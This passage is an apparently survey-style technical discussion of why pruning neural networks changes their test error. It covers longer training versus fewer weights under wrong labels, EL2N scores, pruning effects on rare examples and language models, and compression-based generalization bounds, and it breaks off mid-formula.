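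## The view that pruning helps through longer training and less fitting of wrong labels

Bartoldson and colleagues trained their pruned and dense networks for the same number of epochs. In most experiments with iterative pruning, the pruned network trains for longer, and it may make fewer errors for that reason alone. A network with few weights left may also make fewer errors because it can no longer memorize wrong labels. Jin and colleagues argued in 2022 that both effects are real, and that longer training explains the gains on clean data while having fewer weights explains most of the gains when many labels are wrong.

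They pruned five image classifiers by iterative magnitude pruning with learning-rate rewinding, removing 20 percent of the remaining weights in each round. The networks were LeNet on MNIST, ResNet20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, ResNet32 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet50 on ImageNet. VGG-16 trained for 160 epochs before the first round of pruning and for 150 more after each round. After 21 rounds it had 0.92 percent of its weights left and had trained for 3,310 epochs, about twenty times as long as the dense network.

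### The EL2N score

To see what pruning changes, Jin and colleagues compared the training loss of sparse and dense networks on different kinds of examples. They sorted the examples by EL2N score (short for "error L2 norm"), which estimates how strongly an example influences training. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, define it as

$$\text{EL2N}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(w_t,x)-y\rVert_2.$$

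Here $p(w_t,x)$ lists the probabilities the network gives each class early in training, and $y$ is a list with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. The average is over several networks with different initial weights. Suppose a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the label is the first class, the differences are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the score is 0.37. If the label is the third class, the differences are 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9, and the score is 1.16. The highest possible score is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$.

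The link to influence comes from looking at a single training step:

1. The step moves the weights against the sum of the examples' gradients. Leaving out example $j$ removes its gradient $g_j$ from this sum.
2. The rate at which the loss on any other example falls then changes by at most $c\lVert g_j\rVert$, where $c$ does not depend on $j$.
3. The gradient equals $\sum_k(p_k-y_k)\psi_k$, where $\psi_k$ is the gradient of the network's output for class $k$. If these class gradients are roughly perpendicular and similar in length, $\lVert g_j\rVert$ is roughly proportional to $\lVert p-y\rVert$.

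An example with a low score therefore has little influence on the others at that step. An example with a high score may still have little influence, because gradients from different examples can cancel.

Paul and colleagues found that networks trained on only the higher-scoring half of CIFAR-10 were as accurate as those trained on all of it. The images with the very highest scores were less useful. When they trained networks on 40 percent of the images and varied the range of scores included, the best range left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images. It left out more after they randomized 10 percent of the labels. Some of the top-scoring images were outliers, such as objects at odd angles or against unusual backgrounds, and others had wrong labels. A high score means that an example is hard early in training, but it doesn't distinguish between these causes.

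### Training loss with the original labels

Jin and colleagues divided each training set into 20 groups by EL2N score. With the original labels, at the sparsity with the lowest validation error, the pruned network's average training loss was equal to or lower than the dense network's in every group. The improvement was concentrated in the highest-scoring fifth of the examples, where the loss changed 3.5 to 71 times as much as in the rest. These pruned networks generalized better and fit the training data more closely, but if pruning worked by limiting overfitting, one would expect them to fit it less closely.

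The examples whose loss improved most also mattered for generalization. Jin and colleagues removed the 20 percent of training examples with the largest improvement and trained dense networks on the rest. For four of the five networks, test error was 0.34 to 0.78 percentage points higher than when they removed a random 20 percent. The fifth, ResNet32, showed a similar difference only after they made it eight times as wide.

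At higher sparsity, pruning instead raised training loss on most groups in VGG-16 with 99.08 percent of its weights removed and ResNet20 with 83.22 percent removed. Both networks still had lower test error than their dense versions. Across the datasets, the images whose loss rose most were mainly unusual examples of their class. A few had wrong labels, such as a handwritten 5 labelled as a 3.

To test whether fitting these images does harm, Jin and colleagues trained dense networks on 40 percent of CIFAR-10, including either the images whose loss had risen most or the same number of random ones. Including the affected images raised test error by up to 0.35 points for ResNet20 and 0.54 points for VGG-16. The harm is small, as one would expect in a dataset with few wrong labels.

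### Results with wrong labels

They then replaced between 5 and 60 percent of the training labels with random wrong ones. At its best sparsity, the pruned network had lower test error than the dense one in 11 of 13 settings and matched it in the other two. Pruning reduced test error most for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, by 5.2, 16.1 and 34.6 points with 15, 30 and 60 percent of the labels wrong. Based on most of the error rates that Jin and colleagues list, the reduction at 60 percent was closer to 37 points.

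The loss on each label shows how this happened. It equals $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the network gives to the label. With 15 percent of the labels wrong, the dense VGG-16 had memorized the wrong labels, and its average loss on them was 0.06, which corresponds to a probability of about 94 percent. The pruned network's loss on the same labels was 3.28, which corresponds to a probability of about 4 percent. On the unchanged labels, pruning raised the loss only from 0.03 to 0.31.

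Pruning helped most when the dense network had memorized the wrong labels. The table shows the results for all five networks with 15 percent of the labels wrong. For comparison, it includes the loss from giving every class the same probability.

| Network and data | Dense network's loss on wrong labels | Loss with equal probabilities | Test error, dense | Test error, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
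| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 2.3 | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.59 | 2.3 | 13.4% | 10.0% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.63 | 2.3 | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 4.19 | 4.6 | 38.9% | 38.8% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 7.53 | 6.9 | 26.4% | 26.1% |

The three ResNets had hardly fitted the wrong labels before pruning, so there was little fitting for pruning to undo. However, the average loss on wrong labels only roughly indicates how much pruning will help. With 60 percent of the labels wrong, the dense ResNet20 still had a loss of 2.21 on them, yet pruning reduced its test error from 40.3 to 25.4 percent.

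To test whether ignoring the wrong labels is enough to produce the gain, Jin and colleagues trained new dense networks only on the examples whose labels matched the pruned network's predictions, for the usual number of steps. With 15, 30 and 60 percent of the labels wrong, the dense VGG-16 had test errors of 8.8, 10.1 and 17.8 percent, compared with about 12, 15 and 25 percent for the pruned networks. A dense network can therefore gain at least as much as a pruned one if it does not train on the examples whose labels the pruned network failed to fit. Using a dense VGG-16 to choose the examples brought almost no improvement, because that network had memorized nearly all the wrong labels.

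Light pruning can instead make a network fit wrong labels more closely. While ResNet20 still had more than 10 percent of its weights, its loss on wrong labels was slightly lower than the dense network's, probably because the longer training helped it memorize them. Jin and colleagues report gains at the best sparsity, so their results are compatible with the dip in accuracy that He and colleagues found at moderate sparsity.

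### Separating longer training from fewer weights

To test longer training by itself, Jin and colleagues repeated the full pruning schedule, including the restarts of the learning rate, without removing any weights. To test size, they trained dense networks for the usual time and made each one 20 percent narrower than the last. These were the lowest test errors for VGG-16:

| Wrong labels | Dense | Pruned | Dense, pruning schedule | Narrower dense |
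|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.6% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| 15% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 14.3% |
| 30% | 31.5% | 15.5% | 28.2% | 17.4% |
| 60% | 62.7% | 25.3% | 59.5% | 26.8% |

With the original labels, longer training alone did at least as well as pruning with learning-rate rewinding on all five networks. For VGG-16, the two methods performed equally well at every sparsity up to 99 percent. Narrower versions did worse than pruned versions for four of the five networks.

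With wrong labels, longer training did worse than pruning in 9 of the 13 settings, by as much as 34.2 points. Narrower networks achieved most of the benefit of pruning and, according to Jin and colleagues, were never more than 2.1 points worse than pruned ones. On MNIST with 15 percent of the labels wrong, the narrower LeNet had a lower error rate than the pruned one, 6.1 percent against 10.0 percent. For ResNet50 with wrong labels, the pruned network is 0.36 points ahead in the paper's text, but the narrower network is 1.4 points ahead in its listed error rates.

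Pruning and narrowing also tend to affect the same examples. Jin and colleagues compared one-shot pruning with narrower networks trained for equally long, and for each method they selected the 10 percent of training examples whose loss changed most. They measured overlap as the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either. For VGG-16 with 15 percent of the labels wrong, the overlap was 0.57, compared with 0.05 for two random sets. Across all settings, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.74. The protection against wrong labels therefore seems to come mainly from making the network smaller, whether by pruning or by narrowing.

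The choice of weights to remove seems to matter less. Removing random weights in each round, with the same retraining, gave lower error than magnitude pruning in 9 of the 13 settings with wrong labels. For ResNet32 with 30 percent of the labels wrong, the error was 41.4 percent with random pruning and 43.9 percent with magnitude pruning. Magnitude pruning did better on VGG-16. Random pruning also works much better here than it did for Frankle and Carbin, who trained randomly chosen subnetworks from their initial weights.

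Weight rewinding gives further evidence on longer training, because the final network keeps less of what it learned in earlier rounds. With the original labels, it gave higher test error than learning-rate rewinding on both CIFAR datasets, for example 8.1 against 7.7 percent for ResNet20. With wrong labels, it usually did as well or better. On MNIST with 15 percent of the labels wrong, its error was 4.4 percent, against 10.0 percent for learning-rate rewinding. This is likely because weight rewinding also erases some of the wrong labels that the weights had memorized.

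The workshop paper *On the Generalization Improvement from Neural Network Pruning* also varied the design choices of pruning methods one at a time. Each choice contributed little compared with the improvement from the whole procedure.

### Consequences for the other explanations

On clean data, these experiments are strong evidence against the view that pruning helps by reducing the number of weights, because dense networks achieved the same gains. When some labels are wrong, the number of weights does matter, because smaller networks memorize fewer of the wrong labels.

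The dense networks trained on the pruning schedule also had much more time to move away from their initial weights. If pruning helped on clean data by keeping weights small or close to their initial values, one would expect these networks to do worse than the pruned ones, but they did not. This argument is indirect because Jin and colleagues did not report the size of the weights or how far they moved.

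The noise explanation is harder to rule out. The dense networks matched the pruned ones without losing any weights, and so without any disturbance from pruning. But restarting each round at a high learning rate also disturbs a network, and Jin and colleagues did not test whether these restarts or the extra epochs produced the improvement. Longer training also cannot explain the gains Bartoldson and colleagues found when they zeroed filters only temporarily, because they kept the number of epochs fixed.

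The main results cover only image classification and iterative pruning, with three runs per setting. Jin and colleagues treated two results as different if the average difference was at least one standard deviation from zero. This standard is lenient, so differences of a few tenths of a point on clean data are uncertain. The gains of 15 points or more with many wrong labels are clear, but real labelling mistakes are less random than the ones the researchers added. Annotators tend to confuse similar classes, and a network may find such mistakes easier to learn.

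### Whether pruning removes memorized labels

If some neurons stored the wrong labels and others stored the general rule, one could remove only the memorizing neurons. Liu and Lu (2026) tested this in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* on networks with one hidden layer that learned to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained on half of the 12,769 possible sums, with some answers replaced by wrong ones, and tested on sums with correct answers.

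After training, they ranked the neurons by the largest contribution each could make to the output. They kept the top-ranked neurons, used accuracy on separate validation data to choose how many to keep, and did not retrain. Removing the rest improved test accuracy, especially when few labels were wrong, but the gain was limited.

In a network that has learned modular addition, each neuron's weights follow a wave pattern. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron, test accuracy was nearly perfect, even with 80 percent of the training labels wrong. The networks had therefore learned the rule, but the same neurons also held the memorized labels, so removing whole neurons could not separate the two.

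This suggests that, in general, pruning memorized labels out of a trained network is difficult, and that much of the benefit of pruning comes from retraining with fewer weights. The task was artificial, however, and Liu and Lu removed whole neurons, not individual weights. They also found that beyond the interpolation threshold, larger networks generalized better even with wrong labels, so reducing a network's size is not the only way to limit the damage from those labels.

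### Wrong labels, ambiguous examples and rare examples

Ignoring hard training examples helps only if fitting them does harm. A picture of a cat labelled "truck" teaches the network something false. A picture of a canoe and a paddle is ambiguous if the dataset allows only one label. An unusual but correctly labelled picture can be valuable, because it may be the only one from which the network can learn about similar cases. Paul and colleagues cite theoretical work by Vitaly Feldman showing that a network may need to memorize such examples to generalize well. The EL2N score can be high for all three kinds of picture. On CIFAR-100, Paul and colleagues found no correlation between EL2N scores and a separate measure of how much a network has to memorize an example.

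Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, studied which test images pruning affects. They trained 30 dense ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and 30 more at each of several sparsities. They called a test image a "pruning identified exemplar", or PIE, if the most common prediction among the dense networks differed from the most common prediction among the pruned networks.

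| Sparsity | Test accuracy | PIEs among 50,000 images | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 3,073 | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 5,136 | 637 |

The counts at low sparsity are probably mostly due to chance. With 1,000 classes and a 5 percent significance level, about 50 classes would show a significant change even if pruning had no effect. Rounding the weights to 16 bits, which left accuracy almost unchanged at 76.65 percent, also produced 2,019 PIEs. At 90 percent sparsity, the numbers of changed classes and PIEs are both far above these levels. The classes that got worse lost more accuracy on average than the others gained.

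In a study with 85 participants, people examined 1,230 images without knowing which were PIEs:

| Property of the image | Share of PIEs | Share of other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong, or image too unclear to determine it | 20% | 9% |
| Several objects, so more than one label is reasonable | 59% | 40% |
| Class very similar to others, such as two kinds of crab | 44% | 9% |
| Abstract depiction, such as a cartoon | 6% | 3% |
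| Blurred, black-and-white or otherwise altered | 14% | 14% |

Wrong and unclear labels were more common among PIEs, but about 80 percent of PIEs had neither. Many were correctly labelled images that required a fine distinction or could reasonably have had another label. A wrong label in a test set makes a correct prediction count as an error, whereas a wrong training label can teach the network a mistake.

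Hooker and colleagues also found that pruning hurt predictions on less common kinds of image. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, rare attributes were over-represented among PIEs. Pruned networks were also more sensitive to altered images. At 90 percent sparsity, their accuracy was 40 percent lower, in relative terms, than that of dense networks on ImageNet pictures with one type of added noise, but only 8 percent lower on pictures with changed brightness. The loss of capacity that prevents a network from memorizing wrong labels may therefore also prevent it from learning rare cases.

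Pruning never improved average accuracy in Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. They removed the weights gradually within a single training run, so their pruned networks did not get the many extra training runs that iterative pruning involves. This result is consistent with the view that longer training explains most of pruning's gains on clean data.

Jin and colleagues reply that pruning harms particular groups of examples only at relatively high sparsity, and that shrinking a network in other ways has the same effect. But they measured this on training loss, so their result does not show that pruning to lower sparsity is harmless for rare cases in new data.

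### Evidence from language models

In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to text. They used BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large body of text, and a BiLSTM, an older type of recurrent network, which they trained from scratch. The tasks included judging film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They tried eight pruning methods on four datasets, at sparsities from 20 to 99 percent, with 30 runs per setting and 9,840 runs in total.

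Pruning up to half of the weights usually reduced accuracy slightly, more so for BERT than for the BiLSTM. The BiLSTM sometimes did better than its dense version after iterative pruning, which scored weights by their gradients and fine-tuned the network in each round. The experiment did not include a dense network with the same extra training, so either pruning or longer training could have caused the improvement.

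Pruned and dense models disagreed most on training examples with high EL2N scores. For BERT, up to 80 to 100 percent of the examples in the highest-scoring groups were PIEs. The affected texts were longer and harder to read than average. Tropeano and colleagues conclude that a small drop in average accuracy can hide a large drop on the examples that matter most for generalization.

Tian Jin, who led the 2022 work on image classifiers, later studied pruning while a language model learns from its main body of text. Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, trained models with 58 to 468 million weights and removed 20 to 80 percent of the weights in their linear layers. The best schedules spent about a quarter of the computing budget on dense training, half on gradual magnitude pruning, and the rest on training the sparse model. The final loss followed the formula

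$$L=\frac{A}{\bar N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $\bar N$ is the average number of weights over the course of training, $D$ is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training, and the other letters are positive constants that they fitted to the data. For a dense model, $\bar N$ is its ordinary number of weights.

At 80 percent sparsity, the average was about 40 percent of the original weights. The pruned model was therefore about as good as a dense model of that size, although it finished with only 20 percent of the original weights. This compression is useful, but the formula predicts that the pruned model will have a higher loss than the original dense model trained on the same amount of text.

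Neither effect from the image experiments could have helped much here. The models got no training beyond the fixed computing budget. The longest runs used 189 billion tokens from a collection of 198 billion, less than one full pass, so the models had little chance to memorize examples through repetition. The formula was least accurate at 60 percent sparsity, where its average error was 0.03, compared with 0.007 for dense models. Jin, Humayun and colleagues attribute the larger error to a regularizing effect of sparsity, but they did not test that explanation.

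Pruning a trained language model usually makes it worse too. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) learns a mask over groups of weights instead of using a fixed rule to choose which groups to remove. LLaMA-7B's average accuracy on a set of benchmarks fell from 65.96 to 64.13 percent at 20 percent sparsity, and to 56.07 percent at 50 percent sparsity. DeepSeekMoE-16B, which uses only some of its weights for each token, fell less, from 62.28 to 61.84 percent at 20 percent sparsity. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, also rose in both models at 20 percent sparsity.

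The outcome depends strongly on which neurons are removed. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) reports that, in models specialized for mathematics and programming, removing 30 to 35 percent of the less critical neurons lowered accuracy but left much of it intact, while removing the 10 percent most specific to the task made performance collapse. Fine-tuning recovered much of the loss, especially after heavy pruning, so retraining matters for language models as well, though recovering lost accuracy does not amount to exceeding the dense model's accuracy.

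The choice of test also affects how harmful pruning seems. In *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), pruning reduced accuracy from 46.9 to 37.8 percent when the model always chose its most likely next token. When the model gave ten varied answers to each question, the chance that at least one was correct fell only from 57.0 to 56.3 percent. The pruned model could still produce most of the correct answers, but less often as its first choice.

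*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains why such damage is worse when a model writes text than when it chooses from a list. Pruning changes the model's internal representations and raw output scores only slightly, but converting those scores into probabilities amplifies the changes, which then persist from one generated token to the next. Multiple-choice tests only require the model to rank a few options, so they can miss much of the damage.

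There are exceptions in which pruning improves a language model. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that removes neurons that appear to harm performance. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy rose from 44.90 to 49.68 percent. The method also improved 7- and 8-billion-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families on six benchmarks. Random pruning brought virtually no improvement, so having fewer weights does not explain the gains. The paper compares the method with other ways of adapting a model to a task, and its results may be more informative about adaptation than about overfitting.

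## Bounds for networks that are already sparse

The explanations so far concern why pruning changes a network's error. Other theorems bound the error on new data for networks that are already sparse or can be compressed. Most of these bounds depend on the number of possible compressed networks and how much compression changes the outputs.

### The compression theorem

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, adapted the counting bound to trained networks. Suppose that $f$ is a trained network and $g$ is a simpler one that gives almost the same scores on every training example. If $g$ has $q$ adjustable numbers, each with $r$ possible values, then with high probability

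$$\text{test error}(g)\;\le\;\widehat R_\gamma(f)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{q\ln r}{n}}\right),$$

where $\widehat R_\gamma(f)$ is the fraction of training examples on which $f$ has a margin of at most $\gamma$. The proof has three steps:

1. A margin is the difference between two scores. If compression changes every score by less than $\gamma/2$, it changes every margin by less than $\gamma$. An example that $f$ classifies with a margin above $\gamma$ therefore stays correct under $g$, so the training error of $g$ is at most $\widehat R_\gamma(f)$.
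2. There are only $r^q$ possible versions of $g$. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound limit the gap between test and training error for all of them at once.
3. Adding the two limits gives the theorem.

Arora and colleagues let each score change by $\gamma$. This would require a margin of $2\gamma$ in the first step, but it affects only the constants. With 1,000 numbers of 8 bits each and 50,000 examples, the gap term is about 0.24 in its sharpest form, the same as the plain counting bound gave for 1,000 kept weights and a mask fixed beforehand.

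The theorem allows the choice of compression to depend on both the trained network and the training set. The compression can also use a "helper string", which is any information fixed before seeing the data, such as the random initial weights, without increasing the bound. To apply the theorem to a pruned network, one takes the kept weights as the $q$ numbers and adds a term for the mask if the data determined it.

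### The compressed network and the original

The theorem bounds the error of $g$ but not of $f$. Suppose that $f$ is right on all the training images and wrong on every other image, while $g$ is right on all images. The two networks agree on the training set, so $f$ compresses to $g$, and the theorem guarantees that $g$ has a small error even though $f$ is wrong on almost every new image.

The theorem bounds the error of the pruned network $g$, so it is useful to someone who wants to use that network. But it doesn't determine the dense network's error, so it can't be used to tell whether pruning helped.

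Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021), in *Compression Implies Generalization*, extended the approach to the original network, which had also been the aim of *Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (2019). In the simplest version of their framework, the compression method uses random numbers that are independent of the data. For every possible input, including those outside the training set, the chance that compression changes the output by more than a small proportion must be at most $1/n$. The networks $f$ and $g$ then agree on nearly all new inputs as well, and

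$$\text{test error}(f)\;\le\;\widehat R_\gamma(f)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\Delta\,\widehat R_\gamma(f)}+\Delta\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\log_2(Mn/\delta)}{n},$$

where $M$ is the number of possible compressed networks, and the margin is relative to the length of the output. If every training example has a margin above $\gamma$, only $\Delta$ remains. With $\Delta=0.01$, and leaving constants aside, the gap is then 1 percentage point, compared with 10 points for a bound that uses $\sqrt\Delta$.

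A fuller version lets the compression depend on measured properties of the network and extends the bounds of Arora and colleagues to uncompressed networks. Ordinary magnitude pruning does not fit the simple version because it involves no randomness, so if it changes the output for some input, it does so every time.

### From pruning to random projection

Arora and colleagues first illustrate their theorem with a method that resembles pruning. It applies to a linear classifier whose weight vector $c$ has length 1, with inputs of length 1 and a margin of at least $\gamma$ on every training example. The method keeps weight $c_i$ with probability $8c_i^2/\gamma^2$ (or always, if this exceeds 1) and divides each kept weight by its probability of being kept. Each weight then has the same value on average as before, and at most about $8/\gamma^2$ weights remain. With $\gamma=0.2$, that is about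 200 weights, whether the classifier started with 10,000 or a million.

For any single input, the output changes by $\gamma$ or more with probability at most 1/8. This bound is too weak for a training set of thousands of examples, because it still allows changes that large on some of them.

They therefore switched to random projection, and their method for deep networks removes no weights at all. It treats each weight matrix $A$ as follows:

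1. Before seeing the data, draw $k$ random matrices $M_1,\dots,M_k$ whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$, and put them in the helper string.
2. After training, multiply the matching entries of $A$ and $M_j$ and add the products. This gives one number $\langle A,M_j\rangle$ for each $j$.
3. Rebuild the layer as the average of the matrices $\langle A,M_j\rangle M_j$.

Only the $k$ numbers depend on the training data. The rebuilt matrix approximates $A$, but in general none of its entries is zero.

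The value of $k$ depends on how well the network tolerates small errors in each layer. The spectral-norm bound assumes that every later layer magnifies an error as much as it can, but real networks magnify errors much less. Arora and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a tenth of the input's norm to the input of one layer of a VGG-19 network, and the effect faded rapidly in later layers.

They measure this tolerance by a layer's "cushion", the largest number $\mu_i$ for which

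$$\mu_i\,\lVert A_i\rVert_F\,\lVert x\rVert\;\le\;\lVert A_i x\rVert$$

for every input $x$ that reaches layer $i$ during a pass through the training set. Here $\lVert A_i\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of random weights has a cushion of about 0.03. If training aligns the layer with its inputs so that the cushion rises to 0.1, the layer needs only a tenth as many numbers. The full bound on the compressed network's test error is

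$$\widehat R_\gamma(f)+\widetilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{c^2L^2\max_x\lVert f(x)\rVert^2}{\gamma^2 n}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{1}{\mu_i^2\,\mu_{i\to}^2}}\right).$$

The quantity $\mu_{i\to}$ is a similar cushion for the layers after layer $i$, and $c$ limits how much a ReLU layer can shorten its input. The theorem also assumes that the network responds almost linearly to small noise. The bound no longer contains the product of spectral norms.

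These are the results for seven layers of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, without the depth, the constants and the logarithms:

| Layer | Weights | Numbers needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 | 95% |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 | 437% |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 | 586% |
| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 | 3.1% |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 | 1.0% |
| 15 | 2,359,296 | 26,584 | 1.1% |
| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 | 1.9% |

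The later layers compress to a few percent of their size, but two of the early ones need more numbers than they have weights. The bound is vacuous because the seven layers together need 4.2 million numbers and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. It is still far below earlier bounds for the same network, the lowest of which, by Bartlett and colleagues, is about $10^{15}$.

The cushions seem to be related to generalization. They were larger in an AlexNet trained on true labels than in one trained on shuffled labels. Late in training, when training error was already near zero, the bound also kept falling along with test error, though by less.

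### A bound for magnitude pruning

Guha, Dubey and Huo (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for MBP via Sparse Matrix Sketching*, applied the compression theorem to magnitude pruning itself. They assume that the trained weights in every layer are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\Psi$. As evidence, they cite the roughly bell-shaped histograms of trained weights that Han and colleagues saw in 2015.

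However, a histogram of the weights does not show that they are independent. Shuffling the weights within a layer leaves the histogram unchanged but usually ruins the network, so most of what the network has learned must be in how the weights are arranged. If the weights were independent draws from one distribution, the network would be no better than an untrained one.

Their pruning rule is also a randomized version of the usual one. It sets a weight $w$ to zero with probability

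$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{w^2}{d\,\Psi}\right),$$

where a larger constant $d$ means heavier pruning. The rule never removes weights on the diagonal of a matrix, because the counting method later in the proof requires them. The proof then goes through five steps:

1. **Change in each layer.** The removed weights form a matrix of independent entries that average zero. A theorem by Rafał Latała limits the expected spectral norm of such a matrix, and Markov's inequality converts this into a limit that holds with a chosen probability.
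2. **Error propagation.** Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in layer $i$. If no layer changes by more than $1/L$ of its spectral norm, the output changes by at most $e\,B\prod_i\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma\sum_i\lVert\Delta_i\rVert_\sigma/\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma$, where $B$ is an upper limit on the length of the inputs.
3. **Rounding.** Each surviving weight moves to the nearest multiple of a small step $\rho_i$, so that the number of possible networks is finite.
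4. **Sketching.** Multiplying a sparse $b$-by-$b$ matrix on both sides by fixed matrices of zeros and ones gives a smaller dense matrix, called a sketch. If no row or column has more than $j$ non-zero entries, a sketch with about $\sqrt{jb}\,\ln b$ rows and columns almost always determines the original. One can therefore count sketches instead of sparse matrices.
5. **Compression theorem.** The required margin $\gamma$ comes from steps 2 and 3, and the number of parameters from step 4.

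If layer $i$ has $N_i$ weights and a larger dimension $b_i$, and $p$ is the keep rate, the resulting bound is

$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\widehat R_\gamma(f)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{L}3\lambda_i\,p\,N_i\,\ln^2 b_i\,\ln\frac1{\rho_i}}\right).$$

The constants $\lambda_i$ are greater than 1, and larger values make the theorem hold with higher probability.

### What the rule does at $d=2$

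With $d=2$, the rule removes 88 percent of the weights that lie half a standard deviation from zero, 61 percent of those at one standard deviation, and 14 percent of those at two. Averaging over the Gaussian distribution gives the sparsity and the share of the squared norm that the removed weights carry:

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{d}{d+2}}\approx0.71,\qquad \left(\frac{d}{d+2}\right)^{3/2}=s^3\approx0.35.$$

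The randomized rule removes about 71 percent of the weights, which carry 35 percent of the squared norm. Exact magnitude pruning at the same sparsity would remove every weight within 1.05 standard deviations of zero, and these carry only 22 percent of the squared norm. It would have to reach 80 percent sparsity to remove as much of the squared norm as the randomized rule does.

The proof may not require the pruning to be random. The entries removed by a fixed cutoff are also independent and average zero, so Latała's theorem should apply to them too, with a smaller error.

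Even under the Gaussian assumption, the theorem covers much less pruning than this example suggests. Removing 35 percent of a wide layer's squared norm changes the layer by $\sqrt{0.35}\approx59$ percent of its spectral norm, but Step 2 allows a change of at most $1/L$. Guha and colleagues used five-layer networks, so the limit is 20 percent, and the rule stays below it only up to about 34 percent sparsity.

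The required margin restricts the bound further. If each of five layers changes by 59 percent, step 2 allows for an output change of $e\times5\times0.59\approx8$ times $B\prod_i\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma$. But no output can be longer than $B\prod_i\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma$, and no margin can exceed $\sqrt2$ times the length of the output. Every training example therefore misses the required margin, and $\widehat R_\gamma(f)$ is 100 percent however large the training set is. Examples can meet the required margin only below about 22 percent sparsity, and Markov's inequality lowers this limit further.

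Sketching doesn't seem to help either. Guha and colleagues introduced it because they considered the plain count of masks and values too large. For a 784-by-784 layer with $d=2$ and 256 possible values per weight, the plain count gives 0.37 million nats for the mask and 1.00 million for the values. The sketching formula gives at least 133 million, ignoring constants the theorem doesn't specify. Its $\ln^2 b_i$ factor alone is 44, whereas including the mask increases the plain count by a factor of only about 1.4.

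In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the closest competing bound was again that of Bartlett and colleagues, which was at least $10^3$ times as large as theirs on MNIST and $10^7$ times on CIFAR-10. Their own bound also stayed lower as they widened the hidden layers from 500 to 2,500 neurons. But they acknowledge that it is still vacuous, so all the bounds compared here exceed 100 percent.

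### The extension to iterative pruning

Guha and colleagues also present a bound for iterative magnitude pruning, based on *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) by Malach, Yehudai and colleagues. They describe that paper as showing that iterative pruning produces accurate networks with few weights, but the theorem they quote from it is about something else.

The theorem considers a target network of depth $L$ and a much larger network of depth $2L$ with random weights between $-1$ and $1$. If the random network is wide enough, then with high probability it contains a subnetwork whose outputs are within $\epsilon$ of the target's. The theorem proves that this subnetwork exists without any training. It does not cover iterative magnitude pruning, which removes small weights in rounds and might never find the subnetwork.

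El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder (2025) point out in *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* that the subnetwork has about as many weights as the target, or more. It is sparse only compared with the huge random network, so the result does not show that the target itself can be pruned.

The extension reduces to a counting bound for sparse networks, which holds however they are found. For a winning ticket from Frankle and Carbin's procedure, one would calculate the bound from the number of remaining weights, the training error and a term for the mask, without considering the rounds of training and pruning.

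### Counting only the non-zero weights

The counting arguments above round the weights to a finite set of values and treat small weights as either present or absent. The bound that Nong and Ledent published in November 2026 needs no rounding and also covers networks whose weights are small without being zero. It measures each layer by

$$\lVert A\rVert_q^q=\sum_{j,k}|A_{jk}|^q,\qquad 0<q\le1.$$

For the four weights 1, 0.5, 0.01 and 0, this sum is 1.51 at $q=1$, 1.81 at $q=0.5$ and 2.56 at $q=0.1$. As $q$ approaches zero, the sum approaches 3, the number of non-zero weights.

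If the sum is small, only a few weights can be large. The proof splits each matrix into one part with the large weights and another with the small ones. It counts parameters for the large weights, as in the VC-dimension bounds, and uses norms for the small ones, as Bartlett and colleagues did.

Suppose a layer has 10,000 weights of size 0.5 and 990,000 of size 0.0005. The large weights have a combined norm of 50, and the small ones about 0.5. Counting all million weights would greatly overstate how much the layer can do, while setting the small ones to zero would change the network slightly. Splitting the weights into large and small groups avoids both problems.

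With the same $q$ in every layer, the bound on the generalization gap has the form

$$\widetilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac Ln}\;\gamma^{-\frac{q}{q+2}}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left[B\,W_i\,\frac{\lVert A_i\rVert_q}{\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma}\prod_{k=1}^{L}\lVert A_k\rVert_\sigma\right]^{\frac{2q}{3q+2}}\right)^{\frac{3q+2}{2q+4}}\right),$$

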